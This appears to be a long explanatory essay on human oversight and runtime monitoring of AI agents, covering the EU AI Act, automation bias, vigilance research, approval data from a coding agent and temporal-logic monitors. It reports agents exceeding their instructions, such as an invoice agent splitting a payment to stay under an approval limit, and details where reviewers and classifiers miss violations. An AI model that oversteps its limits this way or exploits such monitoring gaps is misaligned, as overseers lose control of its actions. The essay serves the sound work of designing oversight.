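Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes much of this a legal duty by requiring human oversight of every system the Act classes as high-risk. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the fields concerned. An agent that only pays suppliers probably falls outside the high-risk categories, but it can still illustrate the provisions.

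The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. Paragraph 1 requires the system to be designed, with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights from intended use and foreseeable misuse, particularly risks that remain after the Act's other requirements have been applied.

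Paragraph 3 requires the measures to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider (the company that supplies the system) can build measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses it) to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider could build in a hold button and specify that officers change shifts every two hours.

Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable the people overseeing it to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

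| Point | The person must be able to | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | The officer knows that the agent misreads handwriting and can see when its mistakes increase |
| (b) | remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | The officer knows that a month of correct payments makes the next one look correct |
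| (c) | interpret the output correctly | The officer knows whether "matched" means that the prices agree or that the goods arrived |
| (d) | decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The officer rejects the proposed payment or pays by hand |
| (e) | intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state | The officer suspends the agent without leaving a transfer half-finished |

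Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

Point (e) requires a means of interruption but does not specify who should use it or when. Point (b) requires the provider to enable people to stay aware of automation bias, but people who know about a bias can still have it. Sterz and colleagues, who analysed a near-final version of the Act, find point (b) out of place among the technical provisions because it singles out one psychological effect and omits others, such as exhaustion.

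They match points (d) and (e) to causal power and self-control, and points (a) and (c) to epistemic access. Fitting intentions have almost no counterpart in the law, because it regulates what people do. They also observe that paragraph 4 covers understanding the system's output but not its input. This is a serious gap for the finance officer, because a forged invoice can produce a clear output.

The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A deployer that assigned it to someone with no power to stop the system would therefore break the law. Deployers must also monitor the system, and if they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk, they must suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

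The Act treats human oversight and automatic enforcement as complementary. A passage reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu calls, where appropriate, for systems to have built-in constraints that they cannot override and to respond to a human operator.

Nobody yet has a settled way to check whether oversight is "effective". Inspectors can verify documentation or cybersecurity against a checklist or a threshold, but according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), such methods cannot easily assess effective oversight. European standards bodies are supposed to supply more detail. Even so, Sterz and colleagues expect that courts will have to decide disputed cases, because following a standard creates only a presumption that a company has complied.

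### When Article 14 applies

As of October 2026, Article 14 is not yet binding. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, left its wording alone but postponed the whole set of high-risk requirements to which it belongs, including Article 26. The stated reasons include delays in preparing the technical standards and in setting up national authorities. For stand-alone systems the previous date was 2 August 2026. The new dates are:

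| High-risk system | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in the fields listed in Annex III, such as hiring or credit assessment | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market or in service before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly after that date |
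| Systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The exception in the third row is large. A private employer could install a hiring system in November 2027, never change its design significantly, and stay outside Article 14 for as long as the system runs.

The amendments also narrow the duty for some products. The Commission may limit how Article 14 applies where a product-safety law already gives equal or better protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases. The amendments remove machinery from the main high-risk regime. According to the online guide *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law, and these should apply by 2 August 2028.

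### Blame without control

A duty to oversee can make people responsible for failures they had no real chance to prevent. Suppose the company sends its finance officer 400 approval requests a day. In an eight-hour day this leaves 72 seconds for each, although a proper check takes five minutes. The officer approves a forged invoice for $40,000. The trace shows *auth* before *pay*, so the monitor correctly reports "satisfied". The log identifies the officer who approved the invoice but doesn't show the other 399 requests that day, so the company could use it to blame the officer.

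Gaube and colleagues accept that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, and that responsibility sometimes moves from designers or organisations to individual overseers, who become scapegoats. The illusion can also weaken other protections. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that deployers and the people affected may wrongly assume that operators will catch every anomaly, and so rely too heavily on the system.

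According to Sterz and colleagues, people are morally responsible for an outcome if they had causal power, epistemic access and self-control with respect to it. Responsibility does not require fitting intentions, so a corrupt officer is still to blame. These conditions help show why it is unfair to blame the officer with 72 seconds, who had the power to refuse the invoice but no time to learn that it was forged. Responsibility then falls mainly on whoever set the workload. Sterz and colleagues caution that legal definitions of responsibility differ from theirs, so a court might decide differently.

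Overseers' own perceptions partly follow the same pattern. In an oversight experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These are self-reports, and an employer or victim who reads the log afterwards may judge the overseers more harshly.

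Gaube and colleagues answer that organisations have to design the job so that the overseer can exercise control. The overseer needs the authority to intervene, the skills to do it, an accurate picture of the situation, and enough time. Article 26 mentions authority and training, but covers time only by implication, as part of "necessary support". For the invoice agent, the company can calculate the time needed before anyone takes the job. At five minutes each, 400 requests a day take about 33 hours of work, so the company must employ more than four officers or send them far fewer requests. Training can include planted errors, since Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people who have seen a system's mistakes in training recognise them better later.

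The framework includes a template for recording all this, which Gaube and colleagues tried on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two people were formally responsible for oversight, so each might leave the work to the other. They describe better planning as the benefit, but do not report a measured reduction in harm.

Gaube and colleagues also acknowledge limits that careful job design may not remove. An officer who stops processing invoices because the agent does it will gradually lose the expertise needed to check the agent. Real-time human oversight may not be feasible at all for systems of many interacting AI agents, which they suggest might need guardrails built in before deployment.

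## The case against relying on an operator's attention

Some researchers doubt that a finance officer will reliably catch an invoice agent's wrong payments, even when good job design provides the authority, information and time to check them, because people get worse at noticing faults as faults become rarer. They conclude that a company should not count an operator as a safeguard until it has tested how many violations that operator catches. If the agent proposes 100 wrong payments a year, an officer who catches 14 of them misses 86, compared with 5 for an officer who catches 95.

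### Bainbridge's ironies

The argument predates AI agents. Bainbridge (1983) made it about industrial plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation*. She describes designers who consider operators unreliable and so automate everything they can. The operator keeps the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, and usually also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argues that automating the rest of the work makes these remaining jobs harder.

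Taking over requires skill, which fades in an operator who only watches. A takeover usually comes when something has gone wrong, so it requires more skill than normal operation. The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. She also worried that the first automated plants depended on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that later operators would never have that chance.

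Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Operators therefore need an automatic alarm, and someone then has to notice when the alarm itself fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Bainbridge's last point is that if a computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the company automated the decision because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why human judgement should settle whether the result is acceptable, so Bainbridge calls the operator's task impossible.

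The last step applies less well to the invoice agent than the others do. Companies often automate clerical work because it is cheaper, and a competent officer can still tell a good invoice from a bad one. But that officer's skill and attention fade as much as any plant operator's.

### Green's objection to oversight policies

Green (2022) extended the argument to law and policy in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and found that they are based on the assumption that people can provide this oversight.

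Green argues that the evidence contradicts this assumption. People make errors of omission, when they overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, an officer may miss a supplier's new bank details because the invoice agent didn't mention them. People also make errors of commission, when they follow the system's wrong advice, such as rejecting an invoice that the agent wrongly marked as a duplicate. Training does not remove these errors, and explanations of the algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong.

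Green concludes that the policies do harm as well as failing to help, because the promise of a human check makes a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt and lets vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the damage it causes. He wants to reverse the burden of proof by requiring an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, produce evidence that its proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adoption.

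The claim about false security is harder to test than the claim about human error because it depends on what agencies would have done without the policies. They might have adopted the same algorithms with no check. Green's demand for evidence does not depend on what they would have done. Even if some oversight works, an organisation that proposes oversight can find out whether its own works.

### Why rare violations slip past

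An officer can miss a forged invoice because it looks like a genuine one, or because it looks odd but not odd enough to act on. Signal detection theory measures these two causes separately.

Suppose each payment gives the officer an impression of suspicion, which the theory represents as a number x. For honest payments, x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For wrong payments the mean is d′. This distance, the *sensitivity*, expresses how well the officer can tell the two kinds apart. The officer holds a payment if x exceeds a *threshold* k. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution,

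share of wrong payments missed = Φ(k − d′),

share of honest payments held = 1 − Φ(k).

Raising k reduces needless holds but lets more wrong payments through. The best threshold depends on the proportion p of payments that are wrong, on the cost C_hold of a needless hold and on the cost C_miss of a missed violation. The officer should hold a payment when the expected cost of letting it go is higher than the expected cost of holding it, which gives

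k = d′/2 + (1/d′) · ln[ ((1 − p)/p) · (C_hold/C_miss) ].

As p falls, k rises. The table shows the effect for an officer with d′ = 2 who treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad.

| Wrong payments | Best threshold | Wrong payments missed | Honest payments held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| 1 in 10 | 2.1 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 3.3 | 90% | 0.05% |

The officer is equally perceptive in every row. When one payment in 100 is wrong, the officer makes the fewest mistakes by approving nearly everything, so a high miss rate does not necessarily mean the officer is lazy.

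An employer can change this by making the officer care more about misses. If a missed forgery counts as 99 times worse than a needless hold, the best threshold when one payment in 100 is forged drops back to 1.0. Out of 1,000 payments, the officer then catches about 8 of the 10 forgeries but also holds 157 honest payments, so about 95 per cent of the holds are false alarms. Each false alarm may bring a complaint from a supplier, whereas a missed forgery may stay hidden for months, so everyday experience pushes the threshold up again.

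### Experiments on watching and searching

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could keep a useful watch. Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, described a test in which people sat alone for two hours watching a pointer move round a blank clock face. The pointer moved one step a second, but 12 times in each half-hour, or about once in 150 movements, it jumped two steps. These double jumps came at irregular intervals. The watchers missed about 16 per cent of them in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour. Later researchers have disagreed about the cause. Some of the decline may occur because watchers become less able to detect the signals, and some may occur because they need stronger evidence to report a signal once they learn how rare signals are.

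Most operators, unlike Mackworth's watchers, have other work to do. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people steer and manage fuel by hand in a simulated flight task while an automatic system dealt with faults on the engine gauges. The system sometimes failed, and participants had to notice and step in. Its reliability stayed at either 56 or 88 per cent for some participants and switched between those two levels every ten minutes for others. Participants detected 82 per cent of the system's failures when its reliability varied and 33 per cent when it was constant.

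When monitoring the gauges was their only task, people detected nearly all the failures with either kind of automation. The participants in the main experiment were evidently able to see the faults, but had moved their attention to the work that seemed to need it. Psychologists call this *complacency*. Much the same conditions arise when an officer with other duties oversees an invoice agent with a steady record.

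People are much more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, even when they examine every item. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked participants to look for tools among other objects, a simplified version of screening luggage by X-ray. Participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when a tenth did, and 30 per cent when only one in 100 did. They also gave up searching sooner as tools became rarer.

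Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suggested that many of the extra misses were hasty key presses that people regretted at once. When people could take back their last answer, the extra misses largely disappeared. But when Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) allowed corrections with more realistic luggage images, people still missed many rare targets. A short delay in which the officer can cancel an approval is easy to add and will prevent some mistakes, but not those where the officer never noticed the forgery.

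### Over-reliance on AI advice

None of these experiments involved modern AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions too, including medical diagnosis, though the bias seems to vary in size and persistence with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathology, cites a meta-analysis of earlier medical decision-support software, which estimated that wrong advice made a wrong clinical judgement 26 per cent more likely. This is a relative increase. If clinicians working alone would err in 20 cases out of 100, wrong advice would raise that to about 25.

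Many experiments may also exaggerate automation bias among experts. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker in studies that gave experts a task from their own work, and all four studies that found no bias were of this kind. A finance officer checking invoices is closer to these experts than to an online worker. But even an expert who has a reason to examine each case may behave differently after a month of correct payments.

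An experiment on AI coding agents is closer to the officer's situation. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that failed visibly, and sometimes code with a "silent" defect that caused no visible failure and passed the study's hidden checks. Participants readily identified the faulty code when it failed visibly, but they often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have revealed the fault, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

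The same researchers had earlier interviewed 12 regular AI users, several of whom described approving actions and sending follow-up requests without thinking about the content. Dissanayake and colleagues therefore distinguish between how attentive people feel, how active they are and whether their checks could expose an error.

This result is a problem for the view that people should handle whatever the specification leaves out. A monitor turns any violation of the specification into a visible failure, which people are good at noticing. The cases left to the officer's judgement, such as a plausible email about new bank details, don't violate the specification, so they trigger no alert. The officer is therefore most needed in the conditions where people performed worst.

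### How many agents one person can supervise

Companies rarely want to pay one person to watch one agent. Robotics has a simple estimate of how many machines a person can run, called *fan-out*. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, based it on two measurements: how long a robot can work acceptably without attention (the neglect time, NT), and how long a person needs to set it right again (the interaction time, IT). Then

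fan-out = NT/IT + 1.

Suppose an invoice agent works for 12 minutes before it needs a decision, and each decision takes the officer 3 minutes. The fan-out is 12/3 + 1 = 5. While one agent works alone for 12 minutes, the officer can serve four others for 3 minutes each and return just in time.

This figure is an upper limit because it leaves the officer no free time and assumes that the agents never ask at the same moment. It also ignores the time needed to work out what an agent has been doing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists what an approver has to keep in mind, including the agent's goals, multi-step plan, current state and earlier actions, and argues that current interfaces do not support this load. If the officer needs one extra minute to catch up, the fan-out falls to 12/4 + 1 = 4.

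Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervision of Multiple UAVs*, measured such delays in a simulation of remotely controlled aircraft. Including the time aircraft spent waiting for the operator reduced the predicted capacity by up to 67 per cent. Aircraft waited mainly because operators had lost track of the situation and did not realise that they were needed.

The formula also includes only the help that an agent visibly needs. If the officer spends another 3 minutes per cycle looking for silent mistakes, the interaction time rises to 7 minutes and the fan-out drops to 12/7 + 1 ≈ 2.7, or two agents in practice. A company that plans for five agents per officer in effect leaves no time for these checks.

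As agents improve, it becomes more tempting to assign many of them to one operator. An agent that runs for an hour between 3-minute decisions has a fan-out of 21, so one operator would be following 21 separate lines of work, each of which rarely goes wrong. People miss the most faults when their attention is divided and faults are rare.

### How people approve the actions of AI agents

The largest body of evidence on people supervising AI agents concerns Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic. For a long time, it asked users for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97 per cent.

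Many users avoid permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62 per cent of users have at some point either used that mode or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic analysis of millions of interactions, which found that users' oversight habits change with experience. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 previous sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Over the same range, the share of work steps that users interrupted rose from about 5 to about 9 per cent.

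Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching and stepping in. The figures are compatible with that, but people who have stopped approving actions have more occasion to interrupt, so interruptions would probably rise even if they watched no more closely. People also interrupt for many reasons. According to The Decoder, 32 per cent of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17 per cent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent because the user already had enough help. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) reports that users interrupt only slightly more often on complex tasks than on simple ones, while the agent stops to ask roughly twice as often.

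It is tempting to read an approval rate of 97 per cent as proof that people click without thinking, and Anthropic says that it suggests many do. By itself the rate cannot show this. If a proportion b of requests are bad, and users reject a share h of the bad ones and a share f of the good ones, the overall rejection rate is

r = bh + (1 − b)f.

Anthropic's data give r = 0.03, but h, the figure that matters for safety, could have almost any value. All the cases below have a 97 per cent approval rate.

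| Bad requests in 1,000 | Bad ones rejected | Good ones rejected | Share of bad requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 100% |
| 30 | 0 | 30 | 0% |
| 10 | 5 | 25 | 50% |
| 100 | 30 | 0 | 30% |

If at most 3 per cent of requests are bad, the approval rate is consistent with both perfect oversight and no oversight. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes. This comparison has the same weakness, since people may reject a harmless plan simply because they prefer another.

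Estimating h requires knowing which requests were bad. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Of the 1,053, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic classifier, a model that reviews each action in place of the user, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

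The classifier and the testers also tended to miss the same commands. The classifier let 116 commands through, and testers had stopped only 6 of those, about 5 per cent. A person checking commands after the classifier would have added very little protection in this test.

Anthropic sells the product and benefits from the result. The testers had no project of their own at stake, so they may have cared less than real users do. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the decline over a session comes from comparing different people. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, the classifier missed 17 per cent, and Anthropic warned that it should not replace careful human review of critical infrastructure. Still, these reservations cannot easily explain the whole gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent.

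People do better when bad requests are common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action separately. Another set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. An automatic reviewer made the decisions for a third group.

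The group with rules blocked about 40 per cent of the excessive actions, compared with about 60 per cent in the group that approved each action. Its members had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so they still made most decisions as each action came up. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. The rules cut the number of requests from 18 to about 11 but did not make people more careful with the remaining ones.

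With separate approvals, participants in Yan's study caught about 60 per cent of bad actions, far more than the 13.6 per cent caught in Anthropic's test. The tasks and participants differed too much for a strict comparison, but signal detection theory predicts a difference in this direction, because 39 per cent of the actions in Yan's study were bad, while Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command per session.

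### Whether training, rotation and displays help

There is some evidence that human supervision helps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several studies in which agents working with a person performed better than agents alone. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised an agent on websites designed to trick users into bad choices, and in 14 of 16 tasks they were less likely to fall for the tricks when supervising. They avoided the tricks mainly by being cautious, often ending a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. In signal detection terms, they lowered their threshold, so the improvement does not show that they got better at telling a trick from an honest page. Eight participants also reported that they often missed the agent's actions because they were switching between its written plan and its live actions.

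Good supervisors also do more than pay attention during the run. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent and reviewed it afterwards. These habits reduce the number of faults that someone has to catch live.

Training has a mixed record. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed decades of research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and concluded that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners, that practice alone does not cure complacency, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. Training that includes actual failures works better, but Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) found in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* that even people trained this way did not fully check the system's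 advice. Bainbridge recommended regular practice at doing the work by hand, or on a simulator where that is impossible. She added that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training because their operators get the least practice.

Rotation works against fatigue. When Mackworth's watchers alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, their performance did not decline. But rotation can at best keep people at their starting level. In Anthropic's test, reviewers started out catching about 17 per cent of dangerous commands, so fresh reviewers would still have approved about five out of six. A related method is to have people briefly do the automated task themselves. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) found that people who had done this were better at catching the automation's failures afterwards.

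Displays help most when they make a silent fault visible. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until it is beyond control. Showing the information more prominently helps less. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) moved the automated gauges to the centre of the screen, and people still missed failures of consistently reliable automation. Bainbridge had already argued that operators will not watch even a good display if failure is very unlikely.

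### Planting test cases

A company can also insert its own forged invoices among the real ones, record whether the officer catches them, and cancel any payment that gets through. Airport security services already do something similar with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage, then notifies the screener that the weapon was not real.

Planted cases make violations less rare, which should lower the officer's threshold for reporting one. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* that rarity changed people's threshold but not their sensitivity, and that several attempts to correct the threshold failed. A brief burst of training succeeded when targets were common and people learned at once whether each answer was right. They then kept a better threshold through a period with rare targets and no feedback.

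Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting it. Planted invoices avoid part of this problem if the officer knows that the company, not the agent, produced them. One planted invoice for every 100 real ones adds about 1 per cent to the officer's checking time.

Planted forgeries also measure an officer's catch rate, which an approval rate does not. An officer who catches 29 in a row has shown, with 95 per cent confidence, a catch rate of at least 90 per cent for forgeries of that kind. If the officer misses one, the company needs 46 cases to support the same claim. The officer must be unable to recognise the planted cases, and the test must take place during ordinary work, both early and late in the shift.

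A company can only plant the kinds of fraud it has thought of. It could often write rules for the monitor to detect those, whereas the officer is there mainly to catch the kinds nobody foresaw.

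## What a monitor must observe

A monitor checks the thousandth payment the same way as the first, so it avoids the lapses that make operators miss rare violations. However, it can only check the information it receives, whereas a finance officer can phone the supplier for more. Before a company relies on a monitor to enforce a rule, it has to know whether the monitor can observe the facts in that rule while the agent is running. Some requirements remain undecided no matter how much the monitor observes.

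### Verdicts on an unfinished run

A formula in linear temporal logic is true or false of a whole run, which may never end, but a monitor observes only the beginning. In 2006 Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart addressed this with three verdicts based on every infinite continuation u of the observed trace t. The verdict is "satisfied" if every tu meets the specification, "violated" if none does, and "undecided" otherwise. The continuations include all logically possible behaviour, even behaviour the agent would never produce. A monitor that also estimated what the agent was likely to do next could warn earlier, but would sometimes be wrong.

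*The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) calls the beginning of a trace a *definitive prefix* if it settles whether a property holds. A finite trace can confirm "eventually p" but never refute it, and the reverse is true of "never p". The paper treats "undecided" as a missing answer rather than a third truth value.

A monitor can't work out the verdict on a formula by combining the verdicts on its parts. Before the first step, both halves of "the agent eventually pays or it never pays" (◇*pay* ∨ □¬*pay*) are undecided, but the whole formula is certain to be true. Both halves of "the agent eventually pays or eventually cancels" (◇*pay* ∨ ◇*cancel*) are also undecided, and so is the whole formula. A monitor therefore has to keep track of the formula itself.

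### Rewriting the rule after each step

Formula progression does this by rewriting the specification after each step into whatever the rest of the run still has to satisfy. The rewriting follows a few rules:

| Formula | What remains after the current step |
|---|---|
| a fact p | "true" if p holds at this step, otherwise "false" |
| □φ | (what remains of φ) ∧ □φ |
| ◇φ | (what remains of φ) ∨ ◇φ |
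| φ U ψ | (what remains of ψ) ∨ ((what remains of φ) ∧ (φ U ψ)) |

For "not", "and" and "or", the program rewrites each part and joins the results as before. The verdict is "satisfied" if the formula shrinks to "true" and "violated" if it shrinks to "false".

Let W be the transfer rule for the $14,200 invoice, (¬*pay* U *auth*) ∨ □¬*pay*. Suppose *pay* and *auth* are both false at the first step. The left half becomes false ∨ (true ∧ (¬*pay* U *auth*)), which simplifies to ¬*pay* U *auth*. The right half becomes true ∧ □¬*pay*, which simplifies to □¬*pay*. Together they make W again, so the company must still satisfy the same rule from the second step onward.

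If the officer approves at the second step, the left half becomes true ∨ (…), and the whole formula is true. If the agent pays at the second step without approval, the left half becomes false ∨ (false ∧ …), the right half becomes false ∧ □¬*pay*, and the whole formula is false.

| Step | Approval first: facts | Remaining rule | No approval first: facts | Remaining rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | W | none | W |
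| 2 | *auth* | true | *pay* | false |
| 3 | *pay* | true | *auth* | false |

In the third row nothing can change, because "true" and "false" contain no facts to rewrite.

Engineers more often compile a specification into an automaton, a fixed table of states and transitions. Alamdari and colleagues prefer progression for language-based systems because staff can read the remaining formula, see which rule the agent broke, and add a rule without rebuilding the monitor. The remaining formula can also go into the agent's prompt as a reminder.

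Amjad and colleagues prove that progression yields exactly the three-valued verdicts if the program that simplifies the formulas is powerful enough, but a simple program can miss contradictions. Suppose one department requires the agent to pay an invoice eventually, and another forbids the payment by putting the supplier on a blocked list. The combined rule, ◇*pay* ∧ □¬*pay*, cannot be met, so the correct verdict is "violated" from the start. But each step without a payment leaves the formula unchanged, so a simplifier that misses the contradiction will keep the verdict at "undecided". Alamdari and colleagues cite the view that such cases are rare in real specifications, but a company whose departments write rules separately should probably still check for contradictions before deployment.

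### Requirements that never produce an alarm

Progression shows why the verdict on "every valid invoice is eventually paid", E = □(*invoice* → ◇*paid*), is always "undecided". When an invoice arrives and the agent doesn't pay it at once, progression leaves ◇*paid* ∧ E. The result is the same after a day or a year without payment. When the agent pays, ◇*paid* becomes true and E remains. The verdict is never "false", because the agent might still pay, and never "true", because another invoice might still arrive. Staff can see from the remaining formula that a payment is outstanding, but the formula never triggers an alarm.

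A deadline fixes this. Suppose the monitor takes one step a day, and let ◇≤k *paid* mean that the agent pays today or within the next k days. If today passes without payment, the monitor replaces ◇≤k *paid* with ◇≤k−1 *paid*, or with "false" if k is 0. For an invoice that arrives on day 0 with 30 days to pay, the monitor starts with ◇≤30 *paid*. If the invoice stays unpaid, the formula becomes ◇≤29 *paid* that evening, ◇≤28 *paid* the next, and ◇≤0 *paid* after day 29. If day 30 also passes without payment, the monitor reports a violation. Until then, staff can use the falling number as a countdown.

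Researchers would like to know in advance which requirements are worth monitoring. Under a common definition, a requirement is *monitorable* if, whenever the verdict is still open, some continuation of the run would settle it. The transfer rule is monitorable because an approval or an unauthorised payment would settle the verdict, but E is not, because no continuation would settle it even from the first step. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026) remark in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* that it is not obvious in advance what a monitor can check. There are several competing definitions of monitorability, and Amjad and colleagues rank some of them from stricter to looser.

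The logic can't express some other requirements because they involve arithmetic. The agent that split the $14,200 invoice into two transfers of $7,100 would break a rule such as "no more than $10,000 to one supplier in any seven days without approval". Checking that rule means adding up payments, and a formula built from true-or-false facts can't add. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, makes the same point about error rates over a rolling window and recommends languages that can compute with numbers. Alternatively, the labelling function can do the calculation and pass on the single fact *over_limit*, but somebody then has to verify the calculation separately because it is outside the formula.

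### Lost, repeated and reordered messages

The discussion so far has assumed that the monitor receives every event once and in order, which real channels do not guarantee. Ferguson and colleagues mention that messages from the Mars Science Laboratory, a NASA rover mission, sometimes arrive out of order, and that gaps in drone telemetry cause false readings, so engineers have to tune monitors by hand. Their framework covers four kinds of disturbance: a channel may lose an event, repeat it, corrupt it or swap it with its neighbour.

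The transfer rule depends on the order of events. If the record of a transfer reaches the monitor before the record of an earlier approval, the monitor reports a violation that never happened. If the approval came after the transfer but its record arrives first, the monitor misses a real violation. A lost approval record also causes a false alarm, but duplicate records do no harm. If a fault changes $14,200 to $1,420, the monitor does not check the payment at all.

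The rule "Never pay a supplier on the blocked list" is more robust because swapped or repeated messages don't affect whether it was violated. If the channel may lose messages but never alters them, every violation the monitor reports is real. However, a violation may still go unreported, because a lost message may have been the payment. Numbering the messages would at least reveal the loss.

*Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (2022) proposes that a monitor carry uncertain inputs along as symbols instead of guessing their values. For example, the officer's email, "fine by me if Dana is happy", may or may not be an approval, so the monitor lets a stand for "this is an approval". After the email, the remaining rule is a ∨ W. If the agent then pays, W becomes false and only a is left. The run then complies with the rule only if the email was an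 approval, and the company can ask the officer whether it was.

### Measuring the margin

Signal temporal logic (STL) applies to quantities that vary continuously, such as distance or speed, and its operators have time limits. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for specifying and checking such agents, explains that STL's *robustness* value measures whether a property holds and by how much. This value distinguishes a car that passed a pedestrian at four metres from one that passed at four centimetres, even if both would receive a verdict of "satisfied".

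For a simple condition x > c, the robustness is x − c. "And" and "always" take the smallest value among their parts, "or" and "eventually" take the largest, and "not" reverses the sign. A positive result means the requirement holds, and a negative result means it is violated.

Suppose a car must recognise a nearby pedestrian with a confidence above 0.8 within 0.1 seconds, and its camera delivers a frame every 0.05 seconds. The first three frames give confidences of 0.62, 0.75 and 0.86, so the margins over the threshold are −0.18, −0.05 and 0.06. The "eventually" operator takes the largest margin, so the requirement holds by 0.06. If the third confidence were 0.78, the largest margin would be −0.02, a narrow violation. The monitor can't report that violation until the 0.1 seconds are over.

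When a formula mixes quantities, such as distance in metres and confidence, the minimum compares values that have no common scale. Engineers have to rescale them before the margin means much.

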